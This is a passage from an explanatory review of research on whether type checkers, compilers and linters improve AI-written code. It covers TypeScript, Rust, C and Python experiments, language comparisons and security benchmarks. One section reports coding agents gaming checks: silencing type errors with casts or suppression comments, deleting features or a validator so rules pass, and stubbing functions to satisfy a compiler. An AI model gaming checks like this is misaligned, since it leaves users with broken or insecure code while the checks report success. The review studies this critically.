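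The checker allows `.toString()` only if it can find a way to turn a number into text. It searches a map whose points are types and whose connections are operations that turn one type into another. The researchers' illustration also contains the route `num.isFinite().toString()`, which produces the text "true" or "false". The checker allows this route because the result has the right type, but it would make the function useless. CodeLlama took the sensible route because its training had made that one more likely.

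### Many fewer compiler errors, a few more correct programs

Mündler and colleagues tested six publicly downloadable models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The models wrote TypeScript solutions to two collections of short exercises, HumanEval (159 exercises, four attempts each) and MBPP (384 exercises, one attempt each). Every exercise comes with unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check its answers.

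When the models wrote programs from a description, compiler errors fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, averaged over the six models. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms. For example, Qwen2.5 32B's rise from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval counts as 2.8%.

The two gains differ because compiler errors were only a small share of all errors, and a program that compiles may still be wrong. The table compares the weakest and strongest of the six models on HumanEval. The last row is calculated from the published pass rates.

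| Out of 636 programs | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile, without the checker | 103 | 17 |
| Did not compile, with the checker | 44 | 2 |
| Extra programs that compiled | 59 | 15 |
| Extra programs that passed the tests | 7 | 14 |

Without the checker, 130 of Qwen's 636 programs failed: 17 did not compile, and 113 compiled but gave wrong answers. Type-constrained generation could not have fixed the 113, so even a perfect version would have raised the pass rate by at most 2.7 percentage points. In this experiment, 94% of compiler errors were type errors. GitHub's post treated that figure as a share of all failures, but for Qwen, compiler errors of every kind were 13% of failures.

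Gemma had far more compiler errors to remove, but only 7 of the 59 rescued programs were correct. A weak model that makes a type error has often misunderstood the exercise too, and getting the types right doesn't fix that.

The gain was larger, 37% on average, when the models had to repair programs that did not compile. Compiler errors were a large part of the problem in this task. Without the checker, Gemma 2 2B left 194 of 292 HumanEval programs still unable to compile.

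The design probably overstates the method's benefit a little. The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so the researchers first let each model write freely and kept any program that compiled. They used type-constrained generation only to rewrite the programs that failed. This gave those programs a second attempt that the arm without the checker didn't get, and some of them might have compiled on an ordinary second try.

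The results are also dated, since all six models are from 2024 or earlier. Larger models already made fewer of these errors. For example, the three sizes of Gemma 2, from smallest to largest, produced 103, 45 and 15 programs that did not compile on HumanEval. On short TypeScript exercises, a current model may make almost no errors that a type checker would catch.

### Current models and the Rust compiler

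Type-constrained generation is hard to use with the best commercial models because their makers don't let outsiders control how each token is sampled. It also blocks tokens silently, so the model gets no information about what was wrong and can't go back to change an earlier line. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), by four of the same researchers and a new co-author, tries another approach in Rust.

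While the model is writing, their software adds missing brackets and placeholders that fit any type to the unfinished program, then runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the software stops the model, passes on the error message, and lets it try again. In one of their examples, a function keeps a reference to the header of a message, deletes the header, and then reads the reference. The software catches this as soon as the model starts to use the reference, more than four lines before the end of the function.

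The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, a model wrote its program once with no compiler. In the second, it wrote a whole program, received the compiler's messages, and could try again up to 15 or 20 times, depending on the task. In the third, it also got messages while writing. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash, translated C libraries into Rust and wrote small tools with library functions that had recently changed. The averages below cover both tasks and all seven models.

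| | No compiler | Compiler after writing | Compiler during and after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, average | 34.1% | 79.3% | 86.9% |
| Passed the tests, average | 26.4% | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| Compiled, Opus 4.8 on translation | 48.2% | 92.5% | 97.4% |
| Passed the tests, Opus 4.8 on translation | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |

Compiler messages more than doubled the share of correct programs. This gain was far larger than in the TypeScript experiment, mostly because two-thirds of the Rust programs did not compile at first. The researchers had picked these tasks because they often produce Rust compiler errors.

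However, the programs that compiled were no more likely to be correct with a compiler than without one. About three-quarters of them passed the tests in every arm (77%, 75% and 72%), and about two-thirds did in each arm for Opus 4.8 on translation. The compiler's messages helped more programs compile, but a similar share of those were wrong. As a result, programs that compiled and then failed the tests rose from about 8% of all programs without a compiler to 20% with one. The tests caught these programs here, but in a project with weak tests they could reach users.

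The comparison also doesn't quite isolate the effect of the guardrail. Rust code that fails the compiler's checks cannot run at all, so code in the arm without a compiler still had to pass them, but the model wrote it without compiler feedback. The model also had only one attempt in that arm.

TypeScript allows a cleaner test, because a program with type errors can still run once the types are stripped out. In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) ran TypeScript programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, without checking their types first. The pass rate did not change significantly (p = 0.14), so nearly all the programs the type checker had rejected also failed the tests. The tests made the type checker redundant for those exercises, much as in the example of the invented agent, whose tests caught 58 of 60 type errors.

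Replacing every type in the exercise's function header with `any` also lowered Codex's pass rate by 2.5% (p < 0.001), so the types had helped Codex as information in the prompt, before any checker ran. In Python, removing the type annotations made no significant difference. Codex is several generations old, so these numbers are out of date, but the test would be easy to repeat with a current model.

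### Which errors the messages repair

Most feedback experiments use the simpler arrangement of running the tool after the model has finished. The widest of them, *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026), gave 16 models 699 small C exercises, with and without the compiler gcc. The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.3, the largest model at 70 billion parameters, it rose from 92.0% to 99.9%.

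On the exercises where the compiler helped most, undefined references, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, fell by 87%, and syntax errors by 75%. Answers in the wrong programming language fell by 44%, and answers with badly marked code by 36%. Kjellberg and colleagues think errors fell most where the message named a line or a function, which a model can act on directly. gcc's message is much less helpful when it receives a Python program.

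None of the six categories is type errors, so the study provides more evidence about compilers in general than about type checking. Some of the largest gains may not involve programming mistakes. Qwen 3 4B, which gained 79.4 points, changed an average of 338 lines between its first and second attempts, while the larger Gemma 3 27B changed about 9. Many of Qwen's first answers were probably not usable C programs.

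The researchers measured how closely each program resembled a reference solution, which is a poor guide to correctness, and checked three exercises by hand. They did not run tests on the programs. Across the 48 programs in each arm, the compiler raised the number of correct solutions from 12 to 16 and partly correct ones from 10 to 18, and reduced incorrect ones from 26 to 14.

A linter can report more than compilation errors. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 470 Python programs for tasks where security matters. They ran Bandit, which looks for security weaknesses, and Pylint, a general linter, on each program. GPT-4o then had up to ten rounds to fix the reported issues. The table shows the version of the experiment in which GPT-4o saw all the issues at once.

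| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a security issue (Bandit) | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| With a style issue (Pylint) | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| With a warning (Pylint) | 54.6% | 10.8% |
| With an error (Pylint) | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| Passing the tests | 38.2% | 47.8% |

The number of problems fell most for those that were easiest to fix, such as missing documentation, which GPT-4o could add with little risk. It fell least for Pylint's "error" class, which is the closest to what a type checker reports because it includes using a part of a module that doesn't exist. One of the most common remaining errors was a failure to import a package, which may only mean that the package wasn't installed on the computer where Pylint ran.

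The ten-point rise in passed tests can't be credited to the linters, because GPT-4o also received the details of any test it had failed. *LLMLOOP* (2026) has a similar problem. It puts Java programs through several feedback loops, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes rose from 76.2% to 90.2%, but the overall gain doesn't show how much each loop contributed.

Bandit also supplied both the messages and the score. The researchers' system rejected any fix that made a working program fail its tests. But when a program failed them both before and after a fix, the system kept the version with the lower total severity of issues, so some of the gains may come from programs that don't work. Blyth and colleagues print one proposed fix that removes the warning but leaves a function that doesn't work. The function counts the rows in a database table whose name the caller supplies, and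 Bandit warned that an attacker could insert a command through the name. GPT-4o replaced the name with a question mark, a placeholder that the database fills in safely. This is the standard remedy for values, but the database, SQLite, does not accept a placeholder for a table's name. The new function would fail every time, though the researchers describe the example as two errors successfully resolved.

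### Extra attempts as a confounder

In all these feedback experiments, the arm with the tool had more attempts than the arm without it. A model that writes five programs is more likely to get one right than a model that writes one, even without feedback.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that few had equalised computing effort. He then reran ten techniques on four models with equal budgets of 4, 8 or 16 model calls. The main baseline was best-of-n, in which the model writes several programs independently and software keeps the one with the best score, based partly on results from a static analyser (a tool like a linter).

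Sending the analyser's messages back to the model beat this baseline only on the analyser's own count of issues. A separate model judging quality rated the resulting code lower for all four models. For the two strongest, the feedback also reduced correctness on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, by up to 9.9 points compared with a single attempt. Part of that loss is probably specific to the benchmark, which the models may have seen in training. On programming contests held after their training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than chance could explain.

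This is a serious problem for the before-and-after numbers above, but it doesn't show that static analysis is useless, because best-of-n also used the analyser to choose a program. The result suggests that picking the cleanest of several drafts works about as well as asking the model to fix one. It may not carry over to compilers, whose messages usually point to a definite fault. Generative compilation beat ordinary compiler feedback given the same maximum number of rounds, but by only 3.5 points on average.

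### Agents in whole projects

Exercises of a few dozen lines poorly represent the work that agents now do. The closest experiment with current agents tests a checker for project rules, such as a ban on one part of a program using another. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to ten open-source projects. Three Claude models then tried to repair each change five times alone and five times with the checker's findings. Wynter's company sells the checker, and her team chose the defects.

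With the type checker's findings, the share of runs ending in a repair that compiled and kept the new feature rose from 26% to 69% for Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1. Almost all of the gain came from rules that the agents could not easily infer from the code. Without the findings, the agents still succeeded in 44 of 45 runs on defects visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function whose callers still use the old name. Compilers catch many defects of this kind, but these agents rarely needed that help.

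The checker's findings made one result worse. A change had added an argument to a function but left four calls without it, and the checker reported only one of them. Haiku fixed all four in every run without the checker, but in four of its five runs with the checker, it fixed only the reported call. An agent that treats a partial list of errors as complete can miss the rest.

Wynter's agents had no compiler, so their compile failures give a rough idea of how often current models need one. Of 851 apparent repairs, 50 did not compile. All 50 were in Rust or C++, where they made up 13% and 5% of repairs, respectively. All 30 TypeScript repairs compiled, but they came from only two proposed changes. Nobody ran tests on the repaired programs, so the experiment doesn't show how many worked.

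A type checker can also help agents without rejecting any code. In *SWE-Master* (2026), two models tried to fix real bugs in Python projects, with and without navigation tools built on the type checker pyright. The tools let an agent look up where a function is defined instead of searching for its name as text. Both models did better with the tools, which the researchers attribute to finding the bug faster. Hanenberg's volunteers may have benefited similarly when they used types as labels to find the right classes.

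An agent's own checks are weak evidence that its code is correct, which is why the hidden tests in these benchmarks matter. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extended programs in stages and usually stopped when their own tests passed. Of the stages that ended this way, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. An agent that misreads a requirement tends to repeat the mistake in its tests, and can do the same in its types, because it usually declares those too.

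Nobody seems to have published the most direct experiment, which would give a current agent the same TypeScript project with strict checking on and off, with the same budget each time, and then run hidden tests and attacks on the results. The attacks matter because tests of ordinary behaviour miss security faults. On SusVibes, a benchmark that checks both function and security, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code in about four of every ten tasks.

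### Clearing the error without fixing the fault

An agent that must reach zero errors can do so without fixing the fault. Suppose the online shop's type checker rejects a call because the quantity of kettles is the text `"3"` and the function needs a number. The right repair is to convert the text with `Number(quantity)`. The agent could also write `quantity as any`, a cast that exempts the value from checking, add a comment that suppresses the error, or change the function to accept `any`. All four changes clear the error, but only the conversion stops the customer from getting 31 kettles. Type-constrained generation doesn't prevent this, since a cast to `any` is legal TypeScript.

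*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) reports how many suppressions agents used in a case where they had good reason to use them. The agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and set up TypeScript's checker on two old, private JavaScript projects from one industrial platform, totaling 81,000 lines.

The checker reported 633 errors at the start. Twenty minutes later, at a cost of $25, it reported none. The job had previously taken an experienced developer a full working day.

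The agents added 409 comments that tell the type checker to expect an error on the next line and ignore it. Pohle classifies 383 of these as necessary and 26 as avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, an agent had silenced an error everywhere it appeared instead of once at its source.

Pohle had told the agents not to change what the programs did. After every edit, software converted the code back to plain JavaScript, compared it with the original, and alerted the agent to any difference. The programs therefore behaved as before, so the agents fixed no bugs in reducing the error count from 633 to zero. They marked suspected bugs for a person to review, and the clean report makes any new type error easy to see. These are real benefits, but a manager who tracked only the error count would badly misjudge them.

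Suppression is also the right response to a false alarm. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is genuine, then either repairs the code or suppresses the warning. The researchers instruct the agent to prefer a comment that covers one line over a marker that covers a whole class, because the wider marker could hide faults in code added later.

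Wynter's agents sometimes removed a defect more crudely, by deleting the file that contained it. Working alone, Fable 5.1 removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. Counting defects would have put its success rate at 80%, but it repaired the code in only 45% of runs. The checker's findings alone did not solve this. The three models still removed features in 19, 29 and 17 runs when the checker's check for deleted files was off, compared with 7, 2 and 0 when it was on.

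Some agents then also evaded the deletion check. One project's rules barred a data file from importing code from another layer of the program, but a validator, a function that rejects bad input, used that import. In 21 Python repairs across the study, the agent kept the file and deleted the validator, so the program met the rule but accepted input it should have rejected. Agents porting Bun to Rust similarly replaced functions with placeholders to satisfy the compiler.

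## The same tasks written by AI in different languages

Experiments that switch a checker on and off don't show whether a team should write in Python or Rust, so several researchers have had one model solve the same problem in several languages. Unlike the GitHub study, this design keeps the task and the author the same, although the model may be better at some languages than others.

### Similar success at different costs

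Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, had five models solve 100 programming-contest problems, randomly sampled from LiveCodeBench, in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. This made 2,000 runs. (OCaml is a functional language with strict static types. "Tokenmaxxing" means using up tokens on purpose, for instance to meet an employer's target for AI use.) The agents could run all the tests as they worked, and had at most 40 turns and ten minutes per problem.

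The table shows how many of the 100 problems each model solved, meaning that some version of its program passed every test. The last three columns compare the number of tokens each model produced with the number it produced in Python.

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml | Tokens, Java | Tokens, Rust | Tokens, OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 1.30× | 1.36× | 1.30× |
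| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 1.18× | 1.16× | 1.28× |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 1.34× | 1.57× | 1.54× |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 84 | 79 | 84 | 77 | 1.21× | 1.20× | 1.69× |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84 | 82 | 86 | 62 | 0.85× | 1.07× | 1.44× |

Apart from Gemma's poor result in OCaml, each model's success rate varied by at most seven problems, which chance could easily produce. The costs differed more consistently. To separate language from difficulty, the researchers fitted a regression in which every problem has its own baseline:

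```
log(tokens) = (baseline for the problem) + (effect of the language)
```

GPT-5.5 uses 1.30 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, so a problem that takes 500 tokens in Python should take about 650 in OCaml, and one that takes 10,000 should take about 13,000. The choice of problem mattered far more than the choice of language, accounting for 73% to 97% of the variation in token use, depending on the model.

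Most of the extra tokens went to repairs rather than longer programs. For the three models with public weights, the median finished program was 190 tokens in Python and 272 in OCaml, while the median run used 2,548 tokens in Python and 6,706 in OCaml. Of Gemma's failed OCaml versions, 92% did not compile and 8% gave wrong answers. On one problem it was stuck for 14 versions in a row and sometimes repeated exactly the same broken code. Once it worked out what the OCaml error was, the algorithm it had been using passed every test.

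Gemma's algorithm was right, but the compiler rejected its poor OCaml. A compiler error can mean that the author misunderstood the problem, or only that it doesn't know the language well, so not every error is a bug caught early.

Agents also avoided unfamiliar languages by working in Python first. GPT-5.5 ran some Python while solving 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust ones and 18% of the Java ones. On one OCaml problem, Sonnet spent 23 turns in Python looking for the pattern behind the answer, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first try. This makes the languages harder to compare, because the agent did much of its thinking about the problem without OCaml's compiler.

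The study is good evidence about cost but weak evidence about defects. A model that solves 97 to 100 problems in every language leaves a guardrail almost nothing to improve, and the study measured correctness only with tests the agent could see.

### A small version of Git in 15 setups

In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh describes a similar experiment from March 2026 with a slightly larger program. He had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, write a simplified version of Git with four commands and then add four more. The agent did this 20 times in each of 13 languages, and also in Python and Ruby with a strict type checker.

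Of the 600 runs, 597 passed their tests, so again the languages differed mainly in cost. Ruby, Python and JavaScript were cheapest, at 36 to 39 cents on average for both stages. Rust cost 54 cents, TypeScript 62, and C and Haskell 74 each. Adding the type checker mypy to Python raised the cost from 38 cents to 57.

Endoh concludes that Ruby, Python and JavaScript suit Claude Code best, at least for prototypes, though he discloses that he is one of Ruby's developers. Part of the gap probably comes from project setup. A Python program can be a single file, while a TypeScript or Rust project also needs configuration files. TypeScript took 1.9 times as long as JavaScript in the first stage but only 1.4 times as long in the second, when those files already existed.

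A fault in the test setup caused two of the three failures, both in Rust, so they are not evidence that Rust's rules are hard for an agent. One test looked for the program in the wrong folder, so it failed. The first agent to work in Go avoided this by creating a link from that folder to its own program. From then on, the test checked the Go program whatever language the agent was using. When tested properly, all the Rust programs pass.

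As with the contest problems, the agent could read the tests. Endoh accepts that untested code in the dynamic languages may still contain type errors. The experiment can't show whether it does, which is the most important question for guardrails.

### Why a stricter compiler looks worse

If success rates hardly differ, a researcher might count errors instead. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examines 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models wrote the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust for the same 1,651 contest problems. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the errors by cause and matched human labels on 81% to 91% of a test sample, depending on the language and kind of error.

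The table gives the totals for each language. It also gives the number of errors with certain causes, from the runs with the simpler of two prompts.

| | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that did not compile | 12,304 | 9,953 | 6,996 | 23,416 |
| Programs that failed while running | 9,135 | 5,605 | 8,279 | 11,038 |
| Compile error: missing import | 2,432 | 3,795 | 292 | 2,656 |
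| Compile error: ownership rules | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2,165 |
| Run-time error: number too large | 145 | 62 | 220 | 2,508 |
| Run-time error: unexpected input | 36 | 69 | 1,045 | 1,264 |

Rust has the most failures of both kinds, but much of the difference between languages comes from what each one reports.

Integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, is the clearest case. A Rust development build normally stops with an error when this happens. C, C++ and Java programs normally carry on with the wrong number and print a wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues left wrong answers out of their data because they are harder to classify than crashes, so the same mistake counts against Rust but not against the other three languages.

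Similarly, the usual Java and Rust functions for reading input raise an error if the text has the wrong format, while the usual C and C++ ones often return a wrong value instead.

Rust's guardrails can differ between studies. Wu and colleagues built their Rust programs in release mode, the setting for finished software, which turns off the check for oversized numbers by default. Their agents therefore had a weaker guardrail than the one behind the 2,508 errors in the table.

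The ownership errors are harder to interpret. C has no ownership rules, so its compiler would accept the same mistakes. Some of the programs that Rust rejected would have corrupted memory in C. Others would have worked, because Rust's rules also forbid some code that is safe. Nobody has translated the rejected programs into C to find out how many belong in each group, so the 2,165 errors can't be treated as a count of bugs prevented or of extra mistakes made.

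Some errors involve only formalities. More than half of the C++ compiler errors were missing imports, where a program uses part of the standard library without naming it at the top of the file. Java and Rust load the most common parts automatically. In Java, 593 errors came from leaving out the "public class" wrapper that the study's setup required.

Removing an error also did not usually make the program correct. The models could revise a failed program up to twice after seeing what had gone wrong. Of the ownership errors, 34% remained after these revisions, 54% disappeared but left a program that failed its tests, and 13% ended in a correct program. Missing imports, which seem easy to fix, did no better, with 12% ending in a correct program.

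Most of these models are now old. The newest, GPT-oss 120B, made 102 compiler errors in C++, compared with 2,486 for Qwen 2.5 14B on the same problems. Only one of the 102 was a missing import. Today's agents would probably produce a different mix of errors.

### What short puzzles leave out

A contest program reads some text, calculates, prints an answer and stops. It is usually short enough to fit entirely in the model's context, so the objection to Hanenberg's parser experiment, that types help most with big changes and other people's code, applies here too.

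Puzzles also test memory safety unevenly. Reads or writes outside an array were the most common run-time error in C and C++, at 51% and 60% of the total. Use of freed memory was below 3% in every language. A program that runs for a second and exits has little need to free memory, so it can rarely use memory after freeing it. Long-running software, such as a phone's operating system, frees memory constantly.

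Coding puzzles have no attackers, customers or permissions, so they leave out most of the situations where a guardrail could prevent harm and most of the faults that no guardrail would stop. Finding no difference between languages on puzzles is therefore little evidence about whether they differ on larger programs.

### Attacking the finished program

Web applications are a better test, because strangers can attack them. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, made a benchmark of backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. It has 28 scenarios, such as a service that searches files. A model has to write each one in 14 web frameworks, which are ready-made code for handling requests, across six languages. That makes 392 tasks. Each task works like this:

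1. The model receives a description of the application and a list of its endpoints, the addresses to which other programs send requests.
2. It writes the application in the framework it has been told to use.
3. The benchmark starts the application in isolation and sends it ordinary requests, to test whether it works.
4. The benchmark then attacks it with exploits, which are requests designed to make it misbehave.
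5. The application counts as correct and secure if it passes all the ordinary tests and every attack fails.

Path traversal is a common attack that makes a server open a file outside the folder it is supposed to use. An exploit can test for this by placing a file containing a random string somewhere on the server and requesting it under a name like `../../secret.txt`. If the reply contains the string, the attack has worked.

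The tests and exploits interact with the application only through its endpoints, or by checking effects such as changes to its files and database, so the same exploit can be run against a Python program and a Rust one. A successful attack proves that the program has a flaw, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is secure, because a different one might have worked. The benchmark's security scores are therefore upper limits on how secure the programs are.

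When Vero and colleagues published BaxBench, the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of the applications working. Exploits succeeded against about half of the average model's working programs. Newer models do better. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 81% working and 60% both working and secure, so attackers could exploit about a quarter of its working applications.

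The true share of insecure programs is probably higher. Von Arx and colleagues also had AI write new exploits for the same 28 scenarios, which flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure as the original exploits did. They checked all 71 new exploits by hand and found only one that was unsound. They then built 40 new scenarios. On the ten hardest, which have about five endpoints each, 83% of Sonnet's applications worked but only 25% were also secure.

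*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gives more recent scores, from October, for two Python frameworks. A coding agent wrote a working and secure application in 16 of 28 scenarios with FastAPI and 18 of 28 with Flask. In a separate run, a model without an agent's tools did so in 17 of 28 with FastAPI. When the prompt also included a few sentences of security reminders written to match the exploits, the model did so in 23 of 28, still with FastAPI.

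The same study shows how easy it is to choose a misleading score. In another run, the model received a list of security requirements, and the number of applications that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. The secure share of working applications rose from 65% to 86%, mostly because the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21.

If a model finishes only the easy applications in an unfamiliar language, its working programs may look unusually secure there. Security tests alone can also mislead, because an agent that writes nothing would pass them all. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which tests six recent coding agents, uses the share of tasks that pass both functional and security tests as its main score.

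A compiler can't catch most of the flaws BaxBench tests for, such as path traversal, passwords stored as plain text, and input that the database or operating system runs as a command. Like the missing permission check in the online shop, these flaws don't break any type or memory rules.

### Framework defaults

Even if guardrails don't stop these flaws, the security scores of two languages may still differ because of their frameworks. Django and Flask are both Python frameworks, but Django comes with a login system that scrambles passwords before storing them, while Flask leaves that choice to the programmer. An agent that follows the defaults would store passwords more safely in Django than in Flask.

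Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two agents build the same web application in two codebases, three times each, and then ran 33 exploit tests on the results. They did not tell the agents which security settings to use. They write that the headline scores mostly reflect the framework.

BaxBench covers 14 frameworks in six languages, just over two per language on average. A language's score therefore depends heavily on the defaults of one or two frameworks. Vero and colleagues also found that models did worse in less popular frameworks, which adds a difference unrelated to the language's rules.

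### Pass rates from a scanner

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code, publishes some widely quoted figures on the security of AI-written code by language. It gives models short functions to complete and runs its own scanner on the answers. In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), 62% of the Python answers passed, compared with 58% for C#, 57% for JavaScript and 29% for Java. In its July report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the pass rates were 63% for Python and 30% for Java.

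Read as a verdict on languages, these numbers would be bad news for guardrails. Java has the stricter type checking, yet its pass rate is less than half of Python's. But all four languages are memory-safe, and the tasks cover only four kinds of flaw, none of which a type checker normally catches:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | The code uses an outdated method | 86% |
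| SQL injection | User input becomes part of a database command | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | User input becomes part of a web page and runs there | 15% |
| Log injection | User input forges entries in a program's log | 13% |

The kind of flaw affects scores much more than the language does. Each language has only 20 tasks, five for each kind of flaw, so a single task that every model fails lowers a language's score by five points.

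The scanner may also be more accurate for some languages than others. Von Arx and colleagues point out that scanners use separate rules for each language, miss some flaws, raise false alarms, and perform very differently across languages and frameworks. If Veracode's rules recognised fewer of the ways to clean up user input in Java than in Python, Java would look worse even if the code were equally safe. Testing the code with working exploits instead of a scanner avoids this problem.

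Veracode's spring figures are inconsistent. Every language and every flaw has the same number of tasks, so the four language scores should average to the overall score of 55%, and so should the four flaw scores. But the language scores average 51.5% and the flaw scores 49%. The three figures may come from different groups of models, but Veracode does not explain the difference.

Veracode has an interest in alarming results, and its July announcement ends by recommending its own products. That does not make the results wrong, and the company does disclose that it tests models without an agent's tools and without mentioning security in the prompt. But few companies would deploy code written this way without further checks, so the pass rates don't measure the security of the AI-written code that people use.

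### How much of each language the model has seen

The amount of code in the training data is the hardest of these confounders to deal with. AI companies seldom publish what they train on, so Wu and colleagues use a public code collection, The Stack v2, as a rough guide. After deduplication, it has around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, only 12 of Rust, and even less OCaml. Stricter languages tend to have less code in the collection. If a model makes more mistakes in Rust because it has seen less Rust, and the compiler catches most of them, the two effects could cancel out and make the guardrail look useless.

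The amount of training code alone doesn't explain the results, however. GPT-5.5 used 36% more tokens in Rust than in Python, but also 30% more in Java, even though the public collection has as much Java code as Python code. A lack of examples doesn't explain Java's poor security scores either. Veracode suspects that the models learned too much from Java code written before modern security practices and are repeating its patterns. It has not tested this, but the explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the age and quality of the examples can matter as much as their number.

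By the same reasoning, a strict language could look better than it is. If careful programmers wrote most of the public Rust code, a model might learn careful habits from it and write better Rust for reasons unrelated to the compiler.

A model's familiarity with a language also changes over time, while the language's rules mostly stay the same. A company can train its next model on more Rust, including Rust that earlier models wrote and tests have checked. The extra cost of Rust that Wu and colleagues measured in 2026 may shrink within a model generation or two, and a ranking based on today's models could go out of date just as quickly.

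## Bug-fix commits and vulnerability records in code written by agents

Contest puzzles and benchmark applications never reach real users. To learn how agents' code does in working projects, researchers have begun to count bug-fixing commits, static analyser warnings and published vulnerabilities, as they did for human programmers. This is harder with agents because a project's history often doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

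### One developer and two models

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* mostly avoids that difficulty because it follows a single developer, its first author, who used one known agent at a time. He worked on the AI platform of Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer that switched to a weaker model. From 11 May to 7 June 2026 he used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. For the next four weeks he used another agent program, Opencode, with GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2, which the company ran in compressed form on its own hardware. The platform's web pages are in TypeScript and its servers in Python, so there is a figure for each language in each period.

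The researchers counted a commit as a fix if its message contained "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch" or "correct". Like the search in the 2014 study, this one matches those strings inside longer words, such as "debug" and "dispatch". That matters less here, because 101 of the 113 fixes in the first period and 255 of the 275 in the second had the standard prefix `fix:`. The table assigns each commit to the language of most of its files.

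| | TypeScript, Opus | Python, Opus | TypeScript, GLM | Python, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 48 | 95 | 79 | 228 |
| Fixes | 20 | 46 | 50 | 198 |
| Share of fixes | 41.7% | 48.4% | 63.3% | 86.8% |
| Lines added in the language | 22,151 | 48,666 | 35,593 | 38,813 |

TypeScript had the smaller share of fixes in both periods. Under Opus the gap was 6.7 points, and the usual 95% interval for a gap between two shares is:

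```
gap       =  0.484 − 0.417  =  0.067
variance  =  0.417 × 0.583 / 48  +  0.484 × 0.516 / 95  =  0.0077
interval  =  0.067 ± 1.96 × √0.0077  =  0.067 ± 0.172
```

The true gap could be from 24 points in TypeScript's favour to about 10 in Python's. Under GLM the gap was 23.5 points, give or take 11.5. The researchers write that neither gap is significant, but by their own counts the GLM gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

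### Comparing the two rises

A gap between Python and TypeScript within one period may only mean that servers need more fixes than web pages. A difference-in-differences design compares changes over time, which cancels out anything that adds the same amount to Python's share in both periods. When the developer switched to the weaker model, the share of fixes rose by 21.6 points in TypeScript and 38.4 points in Python. Python's share rose by 16.8 points more, so it looks as if TypeScript's compiler softened the effect of the worse model.

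The difference carries the uncertainty of all four shares, so its interval is wide: 16.8 points, give or take about 21. That includes zero.

The answer changes if one counts fixes per non-fix commit. In Python this ratio rose sevenfold, from 0.94 (46 fixes to 49 other commits) to 6.6 (198 to 30), while in TypeScript it rose 2.4-fold, from 0.71 to 1.72. Python's rise was 2.9 times as large, with an interval from about 1.2 to 7.3, which excludes 1, the value for no difference. Neither scale is the correct one, but there is some reason to prefer the ratio, since the share of commits that are fixes can't exceed 100% and Python's was already close to that.

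Both calculations assume that commits are independent, but these were not. Fixes came in runs, and the longest run under GLM was 58 fixes. If this clustering doubled the variance, the second interval would also include "no difference".

### What else changed

Even a clear difference would show an effect of typing only if nothing else had affected the two languages differently. But the developer added 61% more lines of TypeScript in the second period than in the first, and 20% fewer lines of Python. In the first period he was also building up the project's test system, and 47 of the 113 fixes were repairs to tests or to the machinery that runs them. Many of these, such as raising a memory limit, had nothing to do with mistakes by the model. The study does not break the 47 repairs down by language. If most were in TypeScript, they inflated TypeScript's share in the first period and made its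 later rise look too small.

The average number of lines added per commit also fell in Python, from about 510 under Opus to 170 under GLM, but barely changed in TypeScript (about 460 to 450). A developer who spreads a repair over three commits instead of one records three times as many fixes for the same bug. GLM's Python may have needed many small repairs, or the new agent program may have committed more often when it worked on the servers. Counting fixes per added line makes TypeScript look even better (1.4 per 1,000 lines under GLM, against 5.1 for Python), but it doesn't settle the question, because splitting repairs inflates that rate too.

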